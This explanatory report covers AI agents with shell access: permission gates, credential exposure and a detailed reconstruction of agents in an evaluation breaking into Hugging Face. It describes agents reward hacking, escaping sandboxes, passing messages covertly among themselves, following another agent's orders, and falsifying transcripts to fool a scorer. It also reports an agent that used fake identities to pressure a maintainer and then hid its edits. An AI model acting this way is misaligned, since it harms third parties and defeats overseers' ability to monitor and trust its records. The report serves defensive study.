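# AI agents that run shell commands: irreversible compromise and the limits of what a gate can observe

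## What can an agent do once it can run shell commands?

An AI agent is an AI model running in a loop. The model chooses an action, software carries it out, and the model reads the result. The loop repeats until the model judges the task finished. Many agents can now use a shell, a program that runs typed commands. These commands can read and change files, install software, stop services or connect to other machines. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI are widely used examples of such agents. Their makers designed them for programming, but operators also run agents on production systems, the machines that serve real customers, where an agent acts with the permissions and passwords of whoever deployed it.

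Most commands agents run are harmless. A few could copy a password, open a way into another machine, install a program that survives a restart, or erase the log of these actions. The operator cannot always undo such damage, so it is important to check commands before they run. A gate does this by allowing a command, stopping it, or referring it to a person. Following one command from beginning to end helps show where a gate can be placed.

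### The path of one command

Take `npm test`, which runs the tests of a JavaScript project.

A language model takes in text and produces text, which by itself changes nothing on a computer. An agent can act because some of that text is a tool call, a structured request that names a tool (here Bash, a common shell) and supplies an argument (here the two words of the command). The software around the model, called the harness, finds these requests and executes them.

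A gate can first act between the agent's request and its execution. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's harness checks the command against the operator's deny rules, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and applies the first match, so a broad denial overrides a narrower permission. If no rule settles the matter, the default manual mode shows the user the command and its description, "Run the test suite". The user can approve it once, approve all commands that begin the same way, let an automatic classifier handle later approvals, or refuse. Operators can also add a hook, a program that receives the request before the command runs and can refuse it with a reason. If a hook returns nothing, Anthropic notes, the command has not been approved and the ordinary rules still apply. These checks run in code outside the model, so written instructions to the model influence what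 it attempts but not what the harness permits.

Once the command has passed, the harness gives the text to the shell, which splits it into words, replaces variables with their values and looks up the program. On Linux and macOS, the shell then typically makes a near-copy of its own process (a running program), and the copy replaces its code with the program that the command named. Programmers call these two steps fork and exec, and they call the new process the child and the old one the parent. A child can start children of its own. When the command is `npm test`, `npm` finds the line stored under "test" in the project's files and passes it to another shell, which starts the test program, which may start more. An execution is the command together with all the processes it starts. For `npm test`, that can be dozens of processes, and a reader can't tell from the approved text alone what any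 of them will do.

When a process started by a shell command tries to open a file or a network connection, the operating system checks the request against the user's permissions. A sandbox can add a second control at this point. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes one in which the operator lists the files and network domains that commands may touch, and the operating system enforces that list on every command and its child processes. According to Anthropic, a wider sandbox can enclose the whole agent program, including its file tools and extensions. Operating systems can also vet each new program as it starts. This puts a gate below the shell, where little doubt remains about which program will run, but a gate at that level has no access to the conversation that led to the command.

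### What a child process inherits

By default, a child process inherits its parent's user identity, so it has access to every file that user can read or change. It also inherits the parent's working directory and, on Unix-like systems, many of the parent's open files. It inherits the environment too, a list of named text values that programs use for settings. Developers often put credentials there as well, such as the passwords, keys and tokens that prove identity to a system. For example, suppose a developer keeps a cloud key in the environment and starts an agent. The agent starts a shell, the shell starts `npm`, and `npm` starts the test program, which now has the cloud key even though no test needs it.

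Some toolmakers filter the environment variables that an agent receives. Bernstein's *Environment variable isolation*, the documentation of a small project that launches coding agents, explains that an unfiltered agent would receive database addresses, the build system's tokens and every API key the operator has loaded. *Codex CLI Shell Environment Policy* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how Codex CLI starts with the full environment by default and removes variables whose names contain KEY, SECRET or TOKEN, after which the operator can exclude more. This filter works only if developers name variables predictably, and a variable that holds a database address with a password in it may have a name that contains none of those words.

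Many credentials are stored in files rather than environment variables, and the child process can read those files because it runs as the same user. According to the developer blog Arrange Act Assert, Claude Code's sandbox restricts writing much more tightly than reading by default, so a sandboxed command may still read credential files. A separate setting blocks access to files the operator names and clears sensitive variables before each command. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) reports similar exposure in one of two proprietary agent products attacked for IBM, with permission, in 2025. The container where that product ran its agents' code held root certificates, variables that pointed to internal services, and internal system metadata.

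Security researchers call this kind of power ambient authority. A program has it when the operating system grants its requests based only on the user it runs as. The program never has to specify which of its permissions it is using, or for whom.

### Hardy's confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) is the classic account of what goes wrong under ambient authority. It tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the staff gave the compiler permission to write to that directory, which also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. When one user named the billing file, the operating system opened it because the compiler had permission to write there, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

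It is hard to say which line of code was at fault. The debugging-output code was correct when its programmer wrote it, but became wrong when someone else granted the licence. Checking for the billing file's name would have missed other sensitive files in the directory, and checking for the directory would have blocked people who were entitled to put output there. In Hardy's diagnosis, the compiler held authority from two sources and could not specify which it was using for each write. Tymshare added a system call that let a program "switch hats" between authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two hats, and the rule for opening a file grew to fourteen logical operators.

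Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a resource and authorises its use. The user gives the compiler a capability for his own output file, and the compiler already has one for the statistics file. Neither gives access to the billing file. UT Austin's lecture *The Confused Deputy* describes a similar design based on ordinary process inheritance, in which a launcher with few rights of its own opens the output file and passes the open file to the compiler.

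*From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) applies the confused deputy problem, in which a compiler serves two masters, to coding agents. One master is the person who installed the agent, and the other is whatever document or tool description the agent retrieved last. The comparison is good but imperfect. Both of the compiler's masters had given it some authority, whereas a web page gives an agent none, and the agent acts on the page's text with the user's authority. Having the agent choose whose authority to use for each command would not help much either, because the user's request, the files and the tool results all reach the model as one stream of text, and the model cannot reliably tell whose wish a command fulfils. Withholding authority from the programs the agent runs still works. If the test program never receives the cloud key, and the key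 is really out of its reach, then no confusion on the agent's part can make the program use it.

### What "Ring-0 by Default" tested

*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested, among other things, whether it is out of reach. Ring 0 is the most privileged level of a processor, where the core of the operating system runs. The title is a metaphor, since an agent on a developer's account does not run at that level. The paper claims that agents have no less privileged level for text they should not trust, so whatever the model outputs runs with the user's full authority.

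The paper checks which of 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks agents have. It counts 65 as missing and 11 as present with essentially the same meaning. Of these verdicts, 84 rest on reading and argument alone and deserve less weight than the 25 that the researchers tested in thirteen experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. They ran each product in a fresh container without internet access and connected all three to the same model, gpt-6.1-sol. In some runs, a script replaced the model to test whether the harness would block an action regardless of the model's behavior. In others, the model chose what to do, with five runs per condition. A result of five out of five is not conclusive because, as Li and colleagues point out, its 95% confidence interval reaches down to 57%.

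In the scripted tests, a process under any of the three products could read the environment of another process of the same user, including API keys. Clearing one child process's variables therefore does not protect a key that another process still holds. When the researchers asked the real model to read such a secret, it printed the value in five of five runs under Codex CLI and four of five under Claude Code, but masked it every time under Gemini CLI. The paper attributes the masking to the model rather than the harness, but the model was the same throughout, so the instructions and tools that each product supplies probably contributed. The researchers favour that explanation for a similar difference in another test. Because the model was asked to read the secret, these results do not measure how often an agent would steal one, but they do show that no mechanism blocked access. Agents also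 passed their full authority to the sub-agents they started. In all 45 runs, a sub-agent could write outside the project folder if and only if its parent could.

All three agents could also write to their own settings files in bypass mode, which skips approval, and Gemini CLI could do so in its milder "edits" mode too. Anthropic documents this behavior for Claude Code, stating that bypass mode asks for no approval even for writes to the folder with its settings, and recommends the mode only for isolated environments. Li and colleagues showed that the agents can write to these files, but not that the products adopt the changes. According to Anthropic, a running Claude Code session does apply new and changed environment values when the settings file is saved. The experiments did not test whether an altered permission rule would take effect in the same way.

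The finding about records seems the most serious. An operating system's kernel writes the audit log, and the programs being audited cannot change it. An agent's record of its actions is the session transcript, a file its own tools can reach. In bypass mode, Claude Code and Codex CLI rewrote their transcripts. Gemini CLI did not, but only because an unrelated filter rejected the command's syntax. The researchers then added an invented entry to saved sessions and resumed them. All three products loaded the entry as a user message, in 24 of 24 runs, but ignored entries in the wrong format. An investigator who has only the transcript therefore has no independent evidence of what the agent did, and whoever edits the transcript can also steer the next session. Li and colleagues call for an append-only log of every tool call, kept outside the agent, that the agent cannot write to.

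Claude Code's command for stopping a background task reported success while the process kept running, and Gemini CLI had no such command, so an operator cannot count on being able to stop a process after a gate has allowed it. Claude Code and Codex CLI both offer monitors, which are gates that are themselves models. The researchers simulated five kinds of failure in each monitor, such as an empty reply or a dropped connection, and both products blocked the action every time. When the monitors were working normally, Codex CLI's approved 30 of 30 harmless actions and Claude Code's approved 14 of 15, mistaking an action on a harmless test file for irreversible destruction. Both monitors read text that the agent wrote, but the researchers did not test whether such text could win approval for a harmful action.

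### Four origins of a harmful command

The simplest cause of harm is a mistake. The model misreads the task, confuses two machines, or acts on outdated information. Li and colleagues tested the last of these by changing a file after the agent had read it and before the agent wrote to it. In scripted runs, a shell write destroyed the newer content in all three products. With the real model instead of a script, the newer content survived in all 99 valid runs, because the model read the file again or only appended to it. This result is reassuring, but it covers only one kind of mistake and one model. Hegelich and colleagues cite the 2024 ToolEmu evaluation, in which the safest agent failed severely 23.9% of the time, according to the study's own evaluator. Models have changed too much since then for that number to describe current ones.

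Prompt injection is the second origin. Somebody hides instructions in content that the agent reads, and the agent follows them. Li and colleagues consider this the confused deputy in its original sense. The other product that Eykholt and colleagues attacked was an assistant that worked on bug reports on GitHub, the code-hosting site. Anyone who could open a report could include instructions that were not visible on the page. When the owner of the code tagged the report, the assistant started work and read the hidden text too. The testers managed to run their own code on the machine that hosted the assistant, and from there they could reach storage with copies of the subscribers' code. The developers had regarded the tag as consent to "any and all actions performed by the agent", even though the owner could not see the hidden instructions on the page.

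A compromised tool or package can do harm without anyone deceiving the model. The model correctly asks to run `npm test`, and the test program loads a package containing harmful code. After a prompt injection, the harmful command usually appears in a tool call, where a gate can read it, but a compromised package acts inside a process started by an ordinary command. Agents have introduced new kinds of package, including skills, which are bundles of instructions and scripts, and tool servers, which connect an agent to outside services. Li and colleagues found no signatures on skills and no declaration of what a skill may access. Hegelich and colleagues, citing earlier research, warn that a server that was harmless at installation can turn malicious in a later update.

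In the last origin, the operator sets a legitimate task and the agent pursues it by means the operator did not authorise, with no outsider or slip involved. Li and colleagues saw a mild form with Gemini CLI. In four of five runs, one tool refused a file write and the model completed it with another. The researchers had asked for that file, so the model was in a sense only being diligent, but the refusal did little to stop it. The same kind of diligence led to an intrusion on a larger scale in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation.

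The remedy for a harmful action depends on its cause. Blunders call for better models, hidden instructions for distrust of retrieved text, bad packages for package signing, and overzealous agents for tighter limits on the means they may use. These causes can look identical at the gate, because any of them can lead a process to open a file of credentials.

### The four harms in ATT&CK

Defenders already have a vocabulary for describing such events, whatever their origin. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that attackers have used in real intrusions. It groups these techniques by tactic, which is what the attacker wants to achieve at that point. The catalogue assumes there is an attacker, and an agent that causes harm by mistake is not one, but the entries describe behaviour. Hegelich and colleagues use them to label attacks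 on coding agents.

Credential theft, which falls under the tactic Credential Access, means obtaining a password, key or token that the agent's task did not authorise it to take or use. Lateral movement and persistence are both tactics themselves. Lateral movement means going from one compromised machine or account to others, and persistence means making changes that preserve access or keep code running after the session ends or the machine restarts. Log tampering means deleting, altering, forging or switching off records, and is one of the techniques intruders use to hide their activity or weaken defences. An agent that rewrote its own transcript to conceal a command would be tampering with logs.

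## What have agents already done on real systems?

All four harms occurred in one incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test and broke in as part of an attempt to cheat, though nobody had told them to attack the company. Hugging Face and OpenAI have published accounts, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour independently. The three accounts agree on most of the events but differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI and METR also seem to disagree about whether the agents managed to alter their own records.

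### A test with impossible tasks

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent has to break into a piece of software through a known vulnerability and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, to prove it succeeded. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran them without the classifiers that block dangerous cyber activity in its products. A research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and never meant to release did most of what followed. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, took part with reduced safeguards.

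Some of the tasks probably had no solution. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 have never been solved by any model, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from this group. OpenAI had not intended the agents to communicate, and each worked in its own sandbox. But the sandboxes fetched software packages from a shared internal store, a product called Artifactory, and agents began leaving one another messages in its folder names. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used this message board between 8 and 13 July and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents later attacked Hugging Face.

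OpenAI had also cut the sandboxes off from the internet, but agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory and got out. They looked for material about ExploitGym, and Hugging Face seemed a likely place to find it.

### From one dataset to several clusters

On 10 July, one agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that the accounts had permission to upload, and posted the credentials to the message board. Early the next day, an agent uploaded a dataset designed to make Hugging Face's servers expose their own files. When the servers processed it, they returned some of those files, including credentials for the company's production systems. At this point no agent had run a command on a Hugging Face machine. A gate that checked new programs on those servers would have had nothing to check, because the servers' ordinary software had opened the files.

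That afternoon, another agent found a way to make the same servers execute commands, which gave the agents their foothold. Agents eventually ran code on 41 of the servers. They sent commands through a public Hugging Face dataset rather than contacting the compromised servers directly. A script on each server checked the dataset every five seconds, ran any new commands, and uploaded the results to the same dataset. A defender looking only at destinations would have seen Hugging Face's servers exchanging data with Hugging Face's own website. The regular timing of the requests and the direction of the uploads were better clues.

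The servers ran under Kubernetes, software that runs programs in containers across a group of machines called a cluster. From one compromised server, an agent gained root access, the highest level of control on Linux, to the machine hosting it. Shortly before midnight, the agent used the server's access token to read a second secret, which belonged to the tool that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters. With that secret it could list about 54 destinations, and it gained what OpenAI describes as administrator-equivalent, read-only access to the inventory of one cluster. Early on 12 July, other test runs started new containers in two more clusters, one of them with access to the host machine's files. In less than 13 hours, the agents had gone from running code in a single container to having administrative and host-level access across several clusters.

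The agents kept collecting credentials until 13 July. These included keys to several public cloud environments and to Hugging Face's code repositories, staff messaging platform and VPN, the private network employees use to reach internal systems. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which it wrote before it knew whose agents were responsible, describes the same progression from one processing server to cloud and cluster credentials and then to several internal clusters "over a weekend".

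The agents took fairly little, considering how much they could reach. They downloaded four private code repositories, some rows of private datasets, and archives belonging to CyberGym, another cybersecurity benchmark. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, and it verified that its published software was clean. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's later technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He thought it was mapping what it could do and behaving somewhat cautiously. The damage was limited because of the agents' goals. An agent with the same credentials that set out to delete or alter data could have done far more.

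### Staying in, and covering up

The script on the compromised servers gave the agents persistent access, since it accepted commands for as long as it ran. They gained more durable access by using the VPN credentials to enrol a machine outside Hugging Face in the company's private network, so that they could reach protected code without going through a compromised server. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* describes an attacker that rebuilt its access whenever defenders closed one path.

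On 13 July, agents also changed one of Hugging Face's private source repositories and opened a draft pull request, a proposal to merge the change. This triggered the repository's automatic checks, which ran a small piece of the agents' code that sent a signal over the network. Nobody merged the change, and it never reached production. If someone had merged it, the agents' code would have become part of Hugging Face's own software, and replacing stolen passwords would not have removed it. The intrusion ended the same day, after Hugging Face's security team cut network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of the company's day-by-day reconstruction.

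The agents also worked hard to falsify records on OpenAI's side. They had reverse-engineered the flags within hours of setting up the message board, so they could already submit a correct answer to any task. But they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag they had not won in the intended way, though OpenAI had not set up such a check. At least 20% of the agents METR studied showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and some developed a way to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. METR found evidence of such tampering in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. These were small and obvious tests, but METR could not rule out subtler cases.

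METR says that agents altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave it, but OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. They may mean different logs. If they mean the same ones, METR's claim is easier to believe because it describes particular cases, including a command that should have printed one word but appears in the transcript with another. Even in those cases, the steps the agents took to set up the deception stayed visible.

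Li and colleagues had shown that agents could rewrite their session transcripts when researchers told them to. METR saw agents tamper with their transcripts on their own initiative. In every case it saw, the agents were trying to fool the scorer, not a human investigator, but the effect on an investigator who relies on the transcript is much the same.

### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, detected the compromise from a combination of alerts. The company closed the faulty paths in its dataset processing, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the credentials known to be affected, and began replacing others as a precaution. It also changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This change suggests that somebody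 saw the weekend's alerts too late, although Hugging Face does not say so.

Hugging Face then wanted AI models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the commercial models it tried refused, because the requests contained real attack commands and the providers' filters couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. It instead used GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own machines. It estimated that this reduced days of work to hours. Running the model locally also avoided sending the stolen credentials in the logs to another company.

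Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI's own report gives the details. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after Artifactory had crashed under the load, responders discovered that someone had obtained administrator access and created a permanent account. They took the installation offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the paths they knew about. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet the next day.

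Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. OpenAI linked the intrusion to the agents only on 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had cut them off. That day, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials.

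On 19 July, agents running on a different research model found key material and code that the earlier agents had left in a readable part of Artifactory's cache. They used these files to issue themselves new administrator credentials, although they had taken no part in the original compromise and needed no hidden program or account from it. The next day, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages.

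Security companies have since tried to make the incident useful to defenders. Elastic (2026), for example, matches the incident's stages to existing detection rules.

### What the records prove

The most widely quoted figure from the incident is the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered, in about 6,280 clusters of related activity, from logs on a code sandbox the agents had used. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's account, which dates the first action to 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, the agents spent the earlier part of this period preparing from an outside system and only about two and a half days inside the company, so the figure is not a count of commands run on Hugging Face's machines. It also excludes any actions that Hugging Face could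 not recover.

Investigators had several kinds of evidence, some stronger than others. The credentials found in both companies' investigations prove a theft, as does a private file in the agents' storage. A logged command with its output is good evidence that the command ran, if the agent couldn't alter the log. A script is much weaker evidence, because it shows only that an agent wrote a program to do something, not that the program ran or worked.

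The security company HiddenLayer (2026) recovered source code from dozens of tool families, four different programs for controlling compromised machines, command output, and stolen files from two public repositories that the agents had used during the attack. The output and stolen files record things that happened. The four control programs show how the agents meant to keep their access, but don't establish that all four were ever used.

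Agents also replaced a trusted container image, a ready-made package of software, on OpenAI's own network with one they controlled, in an attempt to get a machine in their test to download and run it. OpenAI confirmed the replacement but found no evidence that any machine had run the substitute. This clearly counts as an ATT&CK technique, although it did no known damage. Some other attempts failed outright. For example, one GPT-5.6 Sol agent used a compromised server's credentials to request a wider set of secrets, but Hugging Face's cluster denied the request.

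METR says its data lacked a small fraction of the relevant activity. Its three investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and more than a thousand extremely long transcripts to read, so they had AI agents that they call "often-unreliable" do much of the reading. METR's broad counts are probably sound because they are based on a copy of the message board. Its finer claims, such as how many agents tampered with transcripts, depend more on the automated reading, and METR thinks the true number of tampered transcripts is somewhat higher than its count.

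Hugging Face believes the agents broke in to steal the test's solutions. OpenAI similarly describes the episode as reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the task as its designers intended. METR thinks the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. METR's reading fits the record better, because the agents already had the flags, many had concluded that their tasks were impossible, and they lacked a way to make a flag look legitimately obtained. METR could also read the agents' messages and reasoning, while Hugging Face inferred the motive from their actions. The difference matters for prevention because moving the solutions somewhere safer would not have removed the agents' reason to break in.

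### Stolen files in public storage

These agents put stolen data in public repositories, whereas attackers usually try to keep what they steal to themselves. The agents needed somewhere to exchange files that many separate sandboxes could reach. The compromised servers uploaded their results to a public dataset. One agent encrypted a 16 MB private benchmark archive, split it into five parts and uploaded them to another public dataset. A GPT-5.6 Sol agent copied rows from a private dataset into a public one. Agents also placed secrets from Hugging Face's clusters in public storage, and other test runs later downloaded and decrypted them.

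At least one outsider did the same. HiddenLayer says its monitoring spotted the two repositories during the incident. It automatically listed 547 objects in the repositories and their history, and retrieved 510 of them, including stolen files with their contents largely intact. HiddenLayer sells security products and has a commercial interest in publicizing the find, but the retrieval is strong evidence that anyone could download the files. A criminal with similar monitoring could have copied them just as easily, and a download from a public repository doesn't identify who made it.

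Hugging Face could make the stolen credentials useless by replacing them, but it had no comparable remedy for private data that a stranger had already downloaded. The agents exposed the data further because public storage was convenient, and none of this required malice on their part.

### How often do agents do this unprompted?

An operator can't tell from one incident how likely the next one is, but the Hugging Face case allows a rough estimate of the share of agents that took part. According to METR, the ExploitGym experiments launched tens of thousands of agents. If that means at least 20,000, then no more than about 6% used the message board and no more than 3.5% attacked Hugging Face. Participation was much higher among agents already on the board. METR identified 533 that had been on it for at least four hours when the attack began, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. They acknowledged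 in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. METR found that they joined because it might help the group's research into cheating and because they were generally inclined to help their peers.

The behaviour was rare overall, but nearly all the agents that had found other agents engaged in it. Those agents were not a random sample, because most had been given impossible tasks and had looked for a way around them. OpenAI also found that agents it allowed to reason for longer were more likely to end up on the board.

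"Unprompted" may not be the right word for what most of them did. No person asked for the attack, and nothing in the assigned tasks called for it. But one agent on the board handed out hundreds of assignments, and in a random sample of 30 agents, METR found nine that had received work traceable to it. Those nine were partly following instructions, even though the agent that gave them had no authority to do so. This makes the incident a poor guide to what a lone agent would do. It also differs from a case where a user or an attacker orders an agent to do harm. Researchers can measure that kind of obedience by giving agents malicious instructions and counting how many they carry out. An agent might refuse all of those instructions and still break into a company because it was stuck on its own task.

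The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge, with seven models and two simulated networks. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet that targeted real people or organisations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
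| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Nine runs out of 43 is 21%, but the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. Treating the runs as independent would give a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 35%. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to a single sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent. The figures therefore support the claim that Mythos 5 did this more than once under these conditions, but not a precise rate, and there is too little data to rank the other models.

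In that one effort, the agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent people messages and files to try to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. The agent's use of Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, led to an alert on 28 July. Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* notes that this looked odd to AISI because the agents had legitimate internet access. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July.

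The test conditions made such behaviour more likely. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, and it had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In a number of runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge without exceeding its scope. But AISI warns that this doesn't explain every case, since in some runs an agent exceeded its scope even though it had all the instructions it needed to solve the task properly. AISI also can't say when the agent understood that it was dealing with the real world, or how far it believed it was in a simulation. According to Risky Bulletin, Mythos 5's internal guardrails kept it from hacking more extensively.

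At the end of July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations during testing. Aviatrix, a security vendor, lists the Associated Press report of this among the sources for a page on such incidents. Three breaches don't establish a rate without the number of runs, but they show that the problem isn't limited to OpenAI's models or its way of running tests.

### From tests to ordinary deployments

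It would be a mistake to apply the 21%, or even the 3.5%, to a company that uses an agent to maintain its servers. Such a company will probably keep the developer's safeguards on, and it won't ask the agent to break into anything. AISI says there is no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

Ordinary tasks are often impossible as given, because a link is dead, a file has moved, or the agent lacks a permission it needs. OpenAI describes one such case from May 2026, in a training run unrelated to cybersecurity. An agent had to complete a spreadsheet, but the task referred to Google Drive files it couldn't reach. It tried to compromise Artifactory to get them, and failed. In another training task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular "updated" time, but the interface had no way to set one. The agent discovered that its browser had root privileges, used them to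 gain root access for itself, and changed the time. OpenAI rewarded the agents in cases like these because the tasks counted as completed, and it found that this sort of probing became more common as training went on.

These examples are evidence that agents sometimes attack systems even when a test hasn't put them in the role of attacker. However, the examples come from research models in training, without the instructions and reviews that surround a commercial product. After the incident, OpenAI ran experiments to find out how much those would have helped. With Codex's system prompt and harness, the tendency to compromise systems outside the task during ExploitGym could fall to less than 1% of its earlier level. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary, and a hundredfold reduction can still leave many incidents if millions of people use the product.

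OpenAI also gave transcripts from the incident to its "auto-review" model, a gate that examines commands needing elevated permissions before they run. The gate would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run OpenAI tested. If the first flag ends the run, that should be enough to stop an attack that needs dozens of dangerous actions. If the agent receives a refusal and carries on, it can look for another route, as Gemini CLI did after its file write was refused. Replaying old transcripts can't show whether an agent would get around the gate, because the agents in them never encountered it.

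## How does credential theft lead to lateral movement?

Once the agents had a foothold at Hugging Face, they spread mostly by using credentials they found there. Intruders worked this way long before AI agents existed. *The epidemiology of lateral movement* (2019) calls the technique credential chaining, in which an intruder steals a credential from one system, uses it to log in to another, looks for credentials there, and repeats the process.

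### Where credentials sit

An agent on a production machine may find credentials in any of these places.

| Place | Who can usually read it | What it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration and startup files | Processes of the same user, or everyone on the machine if the permissions are loose | Cloud accounts, code repositories, databases |
| Environment variables | The process that holds them, its children, and often other processes of the same user | Whatever services the developer set up |
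| Command arguments | On many shared machines, every user, while the command runs | The service that the command contacts |
| Logs, shell history and program output | Anyone with access to the record, and the model if the agent reads it | The same services, for as long as the credential works |
| Cloud metadata service, an internal address that gives a rented machine its credentials | Any process on the machine that can reach the address | The cloud resources that the machine's role covers |
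| Cluster service account, an identity that Kubernetes gives to programs | Processes in the container that holds its token | The cluster operations that the account may perform |

Developers also use forwarding sockets, which let programs on a remote machine use a login key without copying it. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) lists these sockets, environment variables and local files as the usual ways secrets reach agents. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a security design for agents in healthcare, reports an audit that found credentials in shell startup files, in workspace settings, and in configuration files that every user of the machine could read.

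Many of these credentials are long-lived. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside services. Of these servers, 88% need credentials and 53% rely on static keys or personal tokens, which typically work until someone cancels them. Only 8.5% use OAuth, a system that issues limited tokens on a user's behalf. The paper also cites a survey that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub, 2,117 of them valid.

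Program output is a special case because the agent reads it. If a program prints a key, the key enters the model's context, where a later prompt injection can get at it without opening any file. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) examined skills whose developers had been careless with credentials and attributed 73.5% of the problems to logs, debug output and similar channels. But printing a real secret seems to be rare among skills as a whole. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) searched the ClawHub registry and flagged 2,511 skills, about 5% of the total. In 433 of them, the code near the print statement seemed to involve a credential, and a check of all 433 found 22 that printed a genuine secret. A wider search and a small sample suggest perhaps 70 more, which would bring the total to about one skill in 500. The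 search covered only the skills' own code, not what an agent might print while debugging.

It is hard to tell how much access a credential gives from where it is stored. A key may give access to one mailing list or control a company's infrastructure. In 2016, for example, attackers found an Uber cloud key in code on GitHub and used it to reach the private data of 57 million users. *Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026), a study of keys exposed on websites, describes this case.

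### Secrets left in the open on a shared cluster

Agents can expose credentials without an attacker. In *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents*, Zheng, Marthen and colleagues (2026) studied a research computing cluster at Harvard from 7 July to 1 August 2026. Its users log in to a few shared machines, called login nodes, where they prepare work and submit it to more than 1,740 other machines. The researchers recorded the processes on the login nodes, in part by sampling them five times a second. They counted a process as an agent's if it descended from a known agent program such as Claude Code or Codex. People who used agents made up 19.5% of the observed users and submitted 55.8% of the jobs.

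On a login node, other users may be able to see the full text of a running command, including any token that an agent passes as an argument or includes in the URL of a repository it clones. The token can then remain in shell history, job scripts or logs on the shared file system. Agents also tend to print commands, inspect logs and copy output into their context, which can spread the token to new files, repositories and requests to the model's provider. Zheng and colleagues found 127 exposed API keys in three weeks.

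The study gives no comparable figure for people, so it doesn't show that agents leak more keys than people do. It also doesn't show that anyone misused the keys. The figure may be too low, because sampling misses processes that finish quickly. The study still makes a plausible case that agents create new openings for attackers on shared machines. For example, some agents responded to permission errors by letting every user read and change the file.

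### Why a stolen credential looks like ordinary work

A service that receives a valid credential usually can't tell who is using it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains that possession of a static key is enough to gain access. The service receives the same key whether the request comes from the intended agent, a compromised one, or one following injected instructions. Even Zheng and colleagues, who could watch the processes, had to infer which activity was an agent's, because agents and people shared accounts.

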